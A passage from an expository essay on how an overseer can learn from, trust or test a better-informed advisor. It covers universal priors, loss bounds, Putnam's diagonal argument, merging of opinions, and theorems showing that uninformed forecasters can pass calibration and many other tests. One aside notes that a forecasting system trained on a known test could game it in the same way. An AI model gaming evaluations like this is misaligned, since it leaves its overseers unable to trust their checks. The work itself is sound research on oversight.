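
The limit also applies to mistakes. Suppose the advisor answers yes-or-no questions with certainty and is never wrong. Whenever the overseer leans the wrong way, she has given the right answer a probability of at most one half, which adds at least 1 bit to her loss. If her weight on the advisor is 2⁻²⁰, she can lean the wrong way at most 20 times, however many questions there are. For an advisor that is sometimes wrong, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that the expected number of mistakes she makes beyond the advisor's grows no faster than the square root of the advisor's expected number of mistakes.

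Such a limit can still be very large. An advisor that needs a one-megabyte program (8 million bits) and gains half a bit a day could stay ahead of a universal learner for more than 40,000 years. A much shorter program might do the same job, but no algorithm can find the shortest one in every case.

### An advisor that starts at one in a million

An overseer can do much better if she puts the advisor on her own list. Suppose an advisor says every evening that there is a 90 percent chance of rain. She gives the advisor a weight of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and the remaining weight to a fair coin.

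If the advisor is right, it gains log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits on the coin on each wet day and loses log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ 2.32 bits on each dry one. On average it gains

0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits a day.

It starts 20 bits down, so her belief in it reaches even odds after about 20/0.53 ≈ 38 days. This is how her forecasts develop if nine days in ten are wet:

| Days | Advisor's lead over the coin (bits) | Her belief in the advisor | Her chance of rain | Advisor's lead over her (bits) |
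|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1 in 26,000 | 50.0% | 5.3 |
| 20 | 10.6 | 1 in 670 | 50.1% | 10.6 |
| 30 | 15.9 | 5.6% | 52% | 15.8 |
| 40 | 21.2 | 70% | 78% | 19.5 |
| 50 | 26.5 | 98.9% | 89.6% | 20.0 |
| 60 | 31.9 | 99.97% | 90.0% | 20.0 |

For the first month she hardly changes her forecasts, and the advisor's are much better. Within about two more weeks, her forecasts become nearly the same as the advisor's. The advisor's lead over her therefore stops growing just short of 20 bits, while its lead over the coin keeps growing.

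If the coin is fair, the advisor loses about 0.74 bits a day. After five wet days and five dry ones, its weight has fallen from one in a million to about one in 170 million. Considering the advisor at all has added only about a millionth of a bit to her loss. A lucky streak is also unlikely to mislead her, because the likelihood ratio, like a gambler's money in a fair game, has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever growing a millionfold.

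This partly answers the worry that nobody can check valuable advice. An advisor is valuable to this overseer because it gives more probability than she does to what happens. Each bit it gains this way doubles its odds against the coin, so it can't keep outperforming her by much without her coming to believe it.

The waiting time depends on her initial doubt and the size of the advisor's edge. A small edge delays her much more than extreme doubt does. With an initial weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰, less than one in 10⁶⁰, she would reach even odds in a little over a year. But if it rains on 51.9 percent of days and the advisor forecasts that rate, it gains only about a thousandth of a bit a day, and she needs about 55 years to reach even odds from one in a million. Someone who makes thousands of bets a day could profit from such an edge and would also see it confirmed quickly, but a person deciding whether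 to carry an umbrella would barely benefit from it.

### Advisors who keep their methods secret

The bound depends only on the probabilities that an advisor announces, not on its methods. Computer scientists study *prediction with expert advice*, in which a forecaster pools the predictions of others and reweights them as outcomes arrive. Sterkenburg shows that the mixture amounts to the same procedure.

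She can pool many advisors this way. If she gives a million of them equal weight, she will be at most 20 bits behind whichever turns out best, even if the others are useless. Over a year of daily forecasts, that averages about 0.05 bits a day.

Unlike Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, the bound covers an advisor that has data the overseer never sees or runs a computation she could not repeat. But she must hear each forecast before she makes her own. Otherwise, a universal learner can rely only on the much larger limit set by the length of the advisor's program, and only if the learner sees the same data as the advisor.

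She has still learned only to defer, so if the advisor stops answering after day 60, she can do no better than flip a fair coin.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Unlike a mixture of named advisors, a mixture of all computable forecasters is not easy to compute. Hilary Putnam published the basic argument in 1963, as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. Putnam required that a universal method of prediction eventually detect every pattern a computer could generate and that a computer be able to carry it out, and he proved that no method can meet both conditions.

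The proof constructs a sequence on which a given computable forecaster fails. In Neth's version, the first day is dry, and each later day's weather depends on the forecast made the evening before. If the forecaster gives rain less than a 50 percent chance, the next day is wet, and otherwise it is dry. From the second day on, the forecaster never gives the actual weather more than a 50 percent chance, so it loses at least 1 bit a day. But a program can generate the whole sequence, and an advisor who runs that program loses nothing.

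An overseer might estimate the chance of rain as (wet days + 1)/(all days + 2), a sensible rule if each day is like a toss of the same coin. Suppose instead that each day is wet when her estimate is below 1/2 and dry otherwise. After one dry day she says 1/3, so the next day is wet. Her estimate rises to 1/2, so the next is dry. It falls to 2/5, so the next is wet. The weather alternates forever, and she never notices because her rule uses only totals.

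The overseer could add an advisor who predicts alternation to her mixture, and she would catch up after a limited loss. But if the enlarged mixture is still computable, there is another sequence that it predicts badly, and another advisor could predict that sequence by running her program and reversing its forecasts. For any overseer who forecasts with a computer program, some other program could stay ahead of her forever, gaining at least one bit a day.

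The weather is unlikely to work against her like this, but a rival trader or military opponent with a copy of her forecasting program might. It would then matter a great deal that she could hear a better advisor before committing.

The universal prior escapes Putnam's argument only because no computer can compute it. Sterkenburg explains that a computer can approximate the probability of a sequence from below by running more programs for longer. But a forecast for tomorrow is a ratio of two such probabilities, so its approximations can move up or down, and there is no way to tell how close they are. An overseer who needs a forecast tonight has to stop the approximation at some point. If a program determines when to stop, the forecasts are computable and Putnam's argument applies to them. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, and that developers would do better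 to examine the assumptions built into the methods they use.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes one computable substitute, the *speed prior*, which gives less weight to programs that are long or slow. Its guarantees are weaker. The overseer's expected number of extra mistakes may keep growing, though slowly, and the guarantees cover only forecasts that a computer can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the amount of data. They may not cover an advisor whose whole advantage is an enormous computation.

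### Weights that depend on the language

Which program is shortest also depends on the programming language. Neth gives the example of predicting the next digit after ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so a universal prior built on Python would favor another zero. But someone could design a language in which the second program is shorter, and a universal prior built on that language might favor a one.

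Defenders of the universal prior reply that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate, because a program of fixed length can translate one universal language into another. They also reply that, although nobody can compute the prior, people can use computable approximations. Neth argues that these two replies undermine each other. Putnam's argument shows that every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may give probability zero to different sequences. Blackwell and Dubins's condition can then fail. Nielsen and Stewart later proved that when it does, at least one of the two approximations must give some probability to their *polarizing*, or moving toward complete disagreement as the same evidence comes in.

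The first reply is limited because the translation program can be any length. Young notes that a sufficiently poor choice of machine makes the error bound arbitrarily large. The theory therefore does not specify how many days an overseer should need to catch up with an advisor.

This is less of a problem when she has particular advisors in mind, because she can set their weights directly. She still has to rely on judgment, since no theorem justifies her choice, but she can work out how much a mistake could matter. A thousandfold mistake in an advisor's starting weight adds about 10 bits to the limit, or 19 days in the rain example.

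### When only some of the data are predictable

Most advisors are good at only some things. A radiologist may be excellent at telling whether a scan shows a tumor but unable to predict what the next scan will look like. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, ask how well a universal learner does in such cases. Their example is a program that learns to tell black-and-white films from color ones. The rule may be short, but the video files are extremely complicated. A learner that treats the files and answers as one long sequence also has to predict the files, so the usual limit on its losses includes the complexity of whatever produced the files.

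Bauwens and Kuznetsov measure the error on each answer by the probability that the learner gave to the wrong one. They prove that the sum of these errors can grow without limit, a little more slowly than the logarithm of the number of questions, even if the right answer is always no. The sum of the *squared* errors stays finite, so the learner can make only a limited number of large errors, but small ones can keep adding up. If a program can apply the rule that gives the right answers within a fixed time limit, the bound on the sum of squared errors grows like a power of the program's length. For rules in general, the best bound they prove grows exponentially.

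The problem arises because the learner has to predict the questions as well as the answers. Bauwens and Kuznetsov point out that the total error stays bounded for a version of the universal prior that takes the questions as given and predicts only the answers. An overseer who weighs advisors by their announced answers already does this. Her 20-bit limit therefore applies to a radiologist's diagnoses, however complicated the scans are, as long as the overseer eventually learns which diagnoses were right.

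### On which sequences the forecasts merge

The limit on the advisor's lead holds on every sequence, but merging can fail on some. Huttegger and colleagues use *algorithmic randomness* to identify the sequences on which merging happens. This branch of computability theory defines what it means for a single infinite sequence to be random relative to a given prior.

The best-known definition of a random sequence is Per Martin-Löf's. In one of his tests, a program lists smaller and smaller sets of sequences, the *n*th of which has a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every set. If a fair coin decides whether each day is wet or dry, the *n*th set might contain all the sequences that start with *n* wet days, and then only the sequence in which every day is wet fails. A *Martin-Löf random* sequence passes every such test. *Schnorr randomness* is less demanding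 because a sequence has to pass only the tests in which a program can also calculate the probability of each set.

The main theorem is about how many bits the advisor expects, each evening, to gain on the overseer the next day. It expects to gain 0.53 bits when it says 90 percent and she says 50, and none when they agree. The theorem assumes that both priors are computable and rule out no finite sequence, and that the advisor's expectation of its total lead over her stays below some fixed number. Any overseer who has given the advisor a positive weight meets this last condition. Under these assumptions, the expected daily gains add up to a finite total on every sequence that is Martin-Löf random relative to the advisor's prior. On any other sequence, the total is infinite for at least one overseer who meets the conditions. A similar theorem holds for Schnorr randomness if a program can also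 calculate the expected total lead.

The result can be read as a description of the advisor's assumptions. If the outcomes obey every statistical law that the advisor's prior implies and a computer could test, all such overseers come to share the advisor's forecasts for the next day. Some overseer may keep disagreeing, perhaps rightly, if the outcomes break one of those laws, because the advisor's view of the world is then wrong.

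The universal prior isn't computable, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that when a computable process generates the data, the prior's forecasts converge to that process's probabilities with probability 1. The forecasts fail to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequences, and nobody has exactly described the sequences on which they succeed.

An overseer would also like to know when she has seen enough data. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) studies a Bayesian who estimates a quantity from a growing body of data. It identifies the random sequences on which the Bayesian's estimates converge to the true value, and the conditions under which a program could calculate how much data a given accuracy requires.

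No such calculation is possible for the universal prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes its convergence as both fast and slow. On a sequence generated by a program, it makes at most about 1.4 mistakes per bit of the program's length, but its remaining uncertainty about the next outcome shrinks more slowly than any function a computer could calculate. Part of the reason is that some distant dates have very short descriptions. A rule that holds until day one billion and then reverses needs only a slightly longer program than one that holds forever, so the universal prior keeps some probability on the reversal until that day has passed. An overseer who predicts with this prior can therefore know that her mistakes will end, but she can't tell whether they already have.

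### Learning only from the actions one takes

An overseer who acts on advice, as in the drug example, sees only the results of her own actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that a Bayesian agent whose prior includes the true environment learns to predict how well its own course of action will turn out. The agent may never learn how well the alternatives would have turned out, and one of them might be much better.

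The thesis shows how badly this can go with an example it calls a *dogmatic prior*. Suppose outcomes range in value from 0 to 1, and an overseer is 99 percent sure that she will get 0 forever if she ever departs from her advisor's recommendations. Departing is then worth at most 0.01 to her. If following the advisor is worth 0.02, she will keep following it, even though something close to 1 might be available. No evidence will change her mind, because as long as she obeys, she will see the same things whether disobedience is disastrous or harmless. The thesis shows that a universal prior can have this defect if someone chooses its programming language badly enough. An overseer with the opposite dogma would never take the advice, so she would never find out if it was good.

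One remedy is to explore. In *Thompson sampling*, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. The thesis proves that this eventually does as well, on average, as an agent that knew the environment from the start. But the proof compares only the choices still available at each point, so it doesn't count opportunities that exploring has already destroyed. A hospital can sometimes try the treatment its advisor ranks second, but a government can't release a system just to learn whether its advisor was right to call it dangerous.

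### Twenty bits on a single night

The bound limits the overseer's total loss in bits, regardless of how much harm a wrong prediction causes. Suppose that on the first evening the advisor says a dam will certainly fail by morning. The overseer's other hypothesis gives this no chance, so she puts the probability at one in a million and does nothing. If the dam fails, the valley floods, and she has lost about 20 bits to the advisor, the most the bound allows. She will believe the advisor completely from then on, but that is too late to prevent the flood.

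The trust she has built up can also fail her. After the 60 days in the table, she gives the advisor odds of about 3,700 to 1. The next evening it says for the first time that rain is impossible. She now gives rain a chance of about 1 in 7,400, and it rains. Her total score is 61 bits, the same as if she had used the fair coin throughout, so by this measure she is no worse off. But if she had used the first 60 forecasts to decide whether to carry an umbrella and this one to decide whether to evacuate the valley, she would have done much better with the coin.

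## Why an uninformed forecaster can pass many tests

So far the overseer has compared the advisor's forecasts with her own. Before she evacuates a valley on its advice, she may want to know whether its probabilities are right, not only whether they have been more accurate than hers. She could set a test in advance and defer only to an advisor who passes. But someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass many such tests.

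*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes the usual setting. A self-proclaimed expert announces a *theory*, which is a prior over all possible sequences of wet and dry days. The overseer's test divides the sequences into those on which she will accept that theory and those on which she will reject it. She doesn't know how the weather works, so she wants a test that an expert who reports the true probabilities will pass with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. Here ε is the small risk of false rejection she is willing to accept.

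An *uninformed forecaster* knows nothing about the events but chooses his forecasts to pass the test. He may choose them by rolling dice. A test is *manipulable* if some way of rolling the dice gives him a high chance of passing on every possible sequence of events. That chance comes entirely from the dice. A company that trained a forecasting system to do well on a known test might produce the same behavior without intending to.

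### Calibration

A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which he gave a 70 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability he uses. Calibration looks like a reasonable test because, as Philip Dawid proved in 1982, anyone who forecasts with the true probabilities will pass it in the long run.

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that an uninformed forecaster can pass the calibration test too. The proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the weather. The forecaster wins if he can randomize; otherwise, Nature wins by choosing the weather as in Putnam's argument. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after its first version.

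Pomatto's lecture slides, *Calibration and Approachability*, give a simple method for a forecaster who says only 25 or 75 percent. The standard is coarse, requiring that in the long run rain follow at most half of his 25 percent forecasts and at least half of his 75 percent ones. He keeps a count *E*, the number of wet days minus the number of dry days after he said 25 percent, and a count *D*, the number of dry days minus the number of wet days after he said 75 percent. If either count is zero or below, he makes the forecast that count tracks. If both are positive, he says 25 percent with probability *D*/(*D* + *E*) and 75 percent otherwise.

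Suppose *E* is 3 and *D* is 1, so that *E*² + *D*² = 10. He says 25 percent with probability 1/4. If it rains, the sum of squares becomes 17 with probability 1/4 and 9 with probability 3/4. If it stays dry, the sum becomes 5 with probability 1/4 and 13 with probability 3/4. The average is 11 in both cases. If negative values count as zero, the sum of squares never grows by more than 1 a day on average. After 10,000 days it averages at most 10,000, so neither count is likely to be much above 100, or 1 percent of the days.

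The weather may depend on all the forecaster's past forecasts, and even on the odds he is using tonight, but not on how tonight's dice land. Putnam's sequence breaks this condition because it reverses the forecast he actually makes.

Hart shows that *N*³ days are enough for an uninformed forecaster to bring his expected calibration error down to 1/*N*. An error of 10 percentage points therefore takes at most 1,000 days, and an error of 1 point at most a million days, or about 2,700 years. But an expert who knew the true chance of rain every evening and rounded it to one of *N* values could need about as long, so the overseer can't identify the uninformed forecaster by how long he takes.

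### Two tosses and four sequences

The overseer could try to design a better test than calibration. A small example shows why this is difficult. Someone is about to toss a coin twice, and the tosses may be biased or linked in any way. The possible sequences are HH, HT, TH and TT. The advisor announces a probability for each, and the overseer rejects his theory if the sequence he rated least likely occurs. If several tie for least likely, he names one of them in advance.

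Four probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be above one quarter, so an advisor who reports the true probabilities fails at most a quarter of the time, and often much less. If TT really has a 1 percent chance and the others have 33 percent each, he fails 1 percent of the time.

An uninformed forecaster picks one of the four sequences at random and announces a theory that gives it a 1 percent probability and the others 33 percent each. Whichever sequence occurs, the chance that he picked it is one in four, so he has a three in four chance of passing. A true expert is guaranteed no better chance than that.

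A pass is therefore weak evidence that the advisor is an expert. A true expert passes between 75 and 100 percent of the time and an uninformed forecaster passes 75 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is at most 4/3. An overseer who starts at even odds ends at 4 to 3 or less.

Making the test harsher or longer doesn't help her tell a true expert from an uninformed forecaster. If she rejects a theory when either of its two least likely sequences occurs, a true expert may fail up to half the time, and an uninformed forecaster who chooses at random which two sequences to call least likely fails exactly half the time. With ten tosses there are 1,024 sequences, and if she rejects a theory only when its least likely sequence occurs, each advisor has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing.

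### The minimax argument

In these examples, the uninformed forecaster's strategy is easy to see. For more complicated tests, an argument from game theory shows that such a strategy exists without constructing it.

The test can be treated as a game in which Nature chooses how to generate the weather, and the forecaster chooses a theory and wins if he passes. If he knew Nature's method, including the probabilities of any random choices in it, he could report the resulting probabilities. He would then pass with probability at least 1 − ε, because the overseer designed the test to pass a true expert. So for each method Nature might use, the forecaster has a theory that passes with at least that probability.

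The uninformed forecaster needs a single strategy that works against every method. Having a strategy for each method doesn't generally guarantee that one strategy works against all of them. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that the inference is valid in a finite game between two players who may randomize. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who knows her opponent's habits can at least break even on average. She can also do so without knowing them, by choosing each move at random with equal probability.

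Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, used a more general minimax theorem, which Ky Fan had proved in 1953, to apply this reasoning to tests that decide by a fixed date and look only at the forecasts made along the way. Olszewski and Sandroni later extended it to tests that examine the whole theory. For such tests:

If a true expert always passes with probability at least 1 − ε, then for any δ > 0 an uninformed forecaster can pass with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every sequence.

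The forecaster can choose δ to be as small as he likes, so it is no obstacle to him. The overseer can't prevent this by using more data or cleverer statistics, because the argument makes no other assumptions about the test. But the forecaster still has to find his strategy. Researchers have found simple methods for calibration, like the one above, but an unfamiliar test might require more computation than he can do. This is one of the conditions under which testing can work again.

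Keeping her test secret gains her nothing if she draws it at random and he knows the odds, because the same argument gives him a strategy against the whole mixture. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that she can gain a little if she anticipates his strategy and he doesn't anticipate her test. In its example, there are two outcomes in a row and four possible sequences. She picks one sequence and, if it occurs, rejects any theory that gave it a probability below 5/8. A true expert passes at least 3/8 of the time. A theory can give a probability of 5/8 or more to only one sequence, so however the uninformed forecaster randomizes, there is at least one sequence to which he gives that much no more than a quarter of the time. If she picks that sequence and it occurs, he passes at most a quarter of the time. This is worse than the expert's 3/8, but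 the test might still reject the expert more than half the time.

### Tests with no deadline

The minimax argument for finite tests relies on the deadline, but *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extends its conclusion to tests without one. Each evening, an expert announces the probabilities for the next day, and an inspector may look at the entire infinite record of forecasts and outcomes before deciding whether the expert passes. If a true expert passes with high probability, an uninformed forecaster can too. The result needs a mild technical condition on the test, and the exceptions that Shmaya constructs rely on the axiom of choice. The result also covers forecasts for the next ten days, or for any other finite period.

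The overseer can do better if she asks for the whole theory before the first day and sets no limit on how long she waits. In *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, Dekel and Feinberg (2005) gave the first test of this kind that no uninformed forecaster can count on passing. Pomatto's slides illustrate the idea with white and black swans, but wet and dry days work equally well.

The overseer can base a test on the event that the first *n* days are all wet and some later day is dry. Under any theory, the probability of this event shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, because no single sequence of days fits the description for every *n*. For each theory, the overseer finds the smallest *n* that brings the probability below 1 percent, and she rejects the theory if the event occurs for that *n*. A true expert then fails less than 1 percent of the time.

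If the theory is that every day is a fair coin toss, *n* is 7. If it gives rain a 90 percent chance every day, *n* is 44. The uninformed forecaster may choose his theory at random, but every theory has a finite *n*, so some number *N* is large enough that he has a 99 percent chance of picking a theory whose *n* is no greater than *N*. If *N* wet days come and then a dry one, he fails with at least 99 percent probability. No method of choosing at random therefore protects him on every sequence.

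This simple version catches nobody if the first day is dry. Olszewski and Sandroni's 2009 test does the same thing around each sequence in an infinite list, chosen so that every opening, however long, begins one of them. An overseer can use their formulas to work out, at least in simple cases, whether to reject a given theory on a given sequence. With Dekel and Feinberg's test, which assumes an unprovable hypothesis about the sizes of infinite sets, nobody could determine this even for a fair-coin theory and a sequence that repeats every three days.

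The results fit together once the tests are sorted by what the advisor has to announce and how long the overseer can wait.

| What the advisor announces | Deadline for the verdict | Can an uninformed forecaster count on passing? |
|---|---|---|
| Each evening, the chance of rain tomorrow | Fixed date | Yes |
| Each evening, the chance of rain tomorrow | None | Yes |
| A whole theory in advance | Fixed date | Yes |
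| A whole theory in advance | None | No |

The whole theory matters because it includes forecasts for situations that never arise. When a dry day ends a long run of rain, the overseer can't work out the theory's *n* unless she knows what the advisor would have said had the rain continued. Someone who forecasts one day at a time never has to say. Shmaya gives an exception that supports this point. If the overseer asks each evening for the probability of something that no finite record can settle, such as rain on infinitely many days, she can use a test that isn't manipulable even though the advisor answers one evening at a time.

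### Why waiting forever doesn't help someone who must act

A test without a deadline can reject an advisor but never pass one, so the overseer can only ever say that the advisor hasn't failed yet. An uninformed forecaster can achieve this too. In the rain example, he could announce a 99.999 percent chance of rain every day. His *n* would then be about 460,000, so he couldn't fail for the first 1,260 years.

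Olszewski and Sandroni proved in a 2008 paper that something similar holds for every test that reliably passes a true expert. The uninformed forecaster can choose any number of days in advance and avoid rejection for that long with probability close to 1 − ε, whatever happens. If a government has to decide within ten years whether to build a dam, he needs to avoid rejection for only ten years.

Olszewski and Sandroni's test offers limited protection even to an overseer who could watch outcomes forever. It catches an uninformed forecaster on nearly all sequences of outcomes, in a topological sense. But for any prior, including the overseer's own, the forecaster can choose a strategy that leaves him at serious risk of failing only on sequences that have almost no probability under that prior. In their 2009 paper, Olszewski and Sandroni say they don't claim that an uninformed expert is likely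 to fail.

Pomatto raises a more philosophical doubt about the rule that makes the test work. If a theory gives endless daily rain a positive probability, the rule requires that probability to approach one as the run of wet days grows. The rule is part of the standard axioms of probability, but David Hume would have asked what justifies it.

### Contracts that only an expert would sign

The overseer might instead offer a contract attractive only to someone who knows the probabilities. If the advisor signed it, she would learn before any outcome arrived that he was informed. Economists call this a *screening contract*. Insurers use the same idea when they offer different policies to attract customers with different risks.

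Olszewski and Sandroni (2007) prove in *Contracts and uncertainty* that no contract can attract informed advisors and deter uninformed ones, even in a setting that seems to favor the overseer. They assume that an informed advisor tells the truth and is willing to pay a lot, and that an uninformed one is as cautious as possible, signing only if he expects not to lose in the worst case. He will still sign any contract that an informed advisor would expect to profit from, no matter what the true probabilities are.

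One of their examples concerns whether it will rain tomorrow. The advisor's payment depends on the probability he announces and on whether it rains, and an informed advisor always expects to gain at least $0.10. If he announces that rain is certain, he gains $1.10 if it rains and loses $0.40 if it doesn't. If he announces that rain is impossible, the payments are reversed. A cautious person who knows nothing about the weather wouldn't choose either announcement outright, since each could cost him $0.40. But if he flips a coin to choose between them, he expects to gain $0.35 whether or not it rains, because he knows the coin's odds.

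The general proof uses the same minimax argument, with payment in place of passing the test. It extends to contracts over many periods if payments are bounded and the advisor discounts later payments.

The last condition explains why this result is compatible with the existence of nonmanipulable tests. If the advisor cared about distant penalties as much as present rewards, the overseer could offer to pay him now and impose a larger penalty if he ever failed such a test, and a cautious uninformed forecaster would refuse. *A Nonmanipulable Test* describes a contract of this kind, and *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* gets a related result, also without discounting, with a contract that pays only for forecasts that improve on what the overseer would have done by default. But an uninformed forecaster can put off failure for as long as he likes, and if he discounts the future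 at 5 percent a year, a million-dollar fine due in 500 years costs him less than a hundredth of a cent today.

### Passing a test and beating a rival

An overseer may reasonably object that passing a test doesn't matter if the advisor's forecasts are useless. Foster and Hart (2022) illustrate this in *Calibeating* with weather that alternates between wet and dry days. One forecaster gives a 100 percent chance of rain before each wet day and 0 percent before each dry one, while another says 50 percent every evening. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

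They recommend the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. Lower is better, as with the score in bits. The Brier score is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

Both scores are calculated from groups of days that received the same forecast. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and how often it rained in that group. The refinement score measures how much the groups mix wet and dry days, and is zero if every group is all wet or all dry. The table adds a third forecaster, who can tell wet days from dry ones but is too cautious.

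| Forecast before wet days | Forecast before dry days | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The cautious forecaster would fail a strict calibration test, yet he is far more useful than the one who always says 50 percent. The overseer can also correct him herself. Foster and Hart prove that if she replaces each of his forecasts with how often it rained the previous times he made that forecast, then on every sequence she will in the long run do at least as well as if he had been calibrated. She can therefore supply the calibration without any knowledge of the weather, but she needs an advisor who can tell one kind of day from another. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that the score in bits divides into the same two parts.

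An overseer can't tell from a score alone whether an advisor is informed. If rain each day is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, the best possible forecaster says 50 percent every evening and gets a Brier score of 0.25. An overseer who wants to pass every true expert has to accept that score, but anyone can get it on any sequence of days by always saying 50 percent.

She could instead require the advisor to beat a rival forecast, such as the coin, but the required margin then matters a great deal. Pomatto gives a way to beat any fixed rival that gives every sequence some probability. If the rival is the coin and the test lasts ten days, the uninformed forecaster picks one of the 1,024 possible sequences at random, gives it zero probability and divides its share evenly among the others. He then outscores the coin unless the sequence he picked occurs, but only by about 0.0014 bits.

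Suppose the overseer demands a lead of 10 bits. If the weather is a coin toss, nobody has more than a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever getting that far ahead, so an uninformed forecaster can no longer count on passing. Neither can an expert who knows that the weather is a coin toss and says so. The theorems don't apply to this test because it doesn't meet their requirement that every true expert should probably pass. The overseer may not mind, because an expert who forecasts 50% can't improve her decisions if she already uses that forecast.

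An overseer can reject an advisor only if he falls 10 bits behind her own forecasts in cumulative log score. An advisor who reports the true probabilities has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever falling that far behind. An uninformed forecaster can pass by repeating her forecasts, but then deferring to him changes nothing. Echenique and Shmaya's *You won't harm me if you fool me* constructs a test that protects an overseer's decisions in a similar way. It passes a true theory, and it passes a false one only if adopting it in place of her initial theory would do her no substantial harm.

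Comparing the advisor's forecasts with the overseer's own requires outcomes for both, which she may not have if she sees only the results of the options she chooses. Babichenko (2026) studies this problem for a decision maker and a competing adviser in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*. The comparison also depends on the overseer's initial theory. Echenique and Shmaya find that a society whose members apply such tests from different initial theories can collectively reject most theories, true or false. If the overseer's own forecasts are poor, an advisor who knows nothing can pass with equally poor forecasts.

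## When an expert can be tested without being matched

An uninformed forecaster can pass so many tests because the overseer has promised to pass every true expert, whatever the truth turns out to be. The overseer can do better by rejecting some theories in advance, but this helps only if the experts she still accepts know things she couldn't soon learn without them.

### Opinions that no evidence can settle

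Pomatto and colleagues show that, without a deadline, what she has to refuse depends on merging. They study *opinions*, meaning probabilities that satisfy Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms for rational choice. These axioms require the probabilities of mutually exclusive events to add up, but only for finite lists of events. Most priors also obey *countable additivity*, which extends the rule to infinite lists. Without it, someone can be certain that a drought will start one day and still give every date a probability of zero.

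Such opinions can prevent merging even when neither observer has ruled out what the other believes. In an example based on one in the paper, one observer is certain that a fair coin toss will always decide whether each day is wet or dry. The other gives this a 50 percent chance and gives the remaining 50 percent to the coin tosses ending one day, with only dry days afterward. But he gives every possible date for the change a probability of zero. Whatever he has seen, he is certain that the change has not happened yet, so the evidence never favors either of his hypotheses. The two observers make identical forecasts for any fixed period, but the first is certain that there will be infinitely many wet days, and the second will always give this a 50 percent chance.

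An opinion P has the *Blackwell–Dubins property* if it merges with every opinion that gives zero probability to all the events that P does. Pomatto and colleagues prove that an opinion has this property exactly when it is not a mixture of two different opinions that agree about every finite record. The second observer's opinion is such a mixture, so it lacks the property.

Their main result has two parts. Here ε is again the risk of rejecting a true expert, and every rejection must come after a finite number of days.

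- If experts may announce any opinion, then an uninformed forecaster can pass any test that true experts pass with probability at least 1 − ε. His own chance is at least 1 − ε − δ on every sequence, for δ as small as he likes.
- If experts may announce only opinions with the Blackwell–Dubins property, there is a test that true experts pass with probability at least 1 − ε and that no uninformed forecaster can manipulate.

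The test in the second part is much like the one that waits for a long run of rain to end, but it doesn't need the dry day. The overseer picks one sequence, such as endless rain. For each opinion, she finds the smallest *n* such that, under that opinion, the probability that the first *n* days are all wet is below ε. She rejects the opinion if those days are all wet. An uninformed forecaster who picks at random from a finite list of opinions is certain to fail if the rain lasts as long as the largest *n* for any opinion on his list.

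Every opinion with the property has such an *n*, but other opinions may not. An expert might be certain that the rain will stop eventually and also certain, for each particular date, that it won't have stopped by then. He then gives any number of wet days a probability of 1, so this test doesn't work on him.

Pomatto and colleagues use the minimax argument, with one extra step, to show that no other test can handle all such experts. The argument requires Nature's options to form a mathematically complete set, which opinions don't, so they let Nature choose from a larger set of probabilities. They then show that for each choice, some opinion makes every possible ground for rejection at least as likely as that choice does. The forecaster can announce that opinion, and the test will rarely reject him because it rarely rejects experts who hold it.

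### What the theorem requires of the overseer

An overseer can test some experts with whom she would never have come to agree. The theorem restricts what the expert may announce but places no condition on what she knows or could learn. In the test above, she needs no prior of her own and only has to count wet days, so she could use it on an expert whose forecasts come from data she will never see. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that she can check only what she could have learned.

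The restriction on experts is also mild. All countably additive opinions satisfy it, as do many that are not countably additive. The definition of an opinion excludes an expert who is certain of the whole sequence, but one wrong forecast is enough to reject him. Merging matters only because some forecasters choose their opinions to pass the test. If forecasters were always honest, the overseer could test any opinion without the restriction, by waiting for an event that the opinion made very unlikely.

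The theorem's main weakness is that it sets no deadline. The number of days depends on the opinion, so an uninformed forecaster can still delay failure for as long as he likes. Pomatto and colleagues also show that no test for all opinions with the property can catch an uninformed forecaster on nearly every sequence, under any of the usual definitions of "nearly every".

### Naming a date in advance

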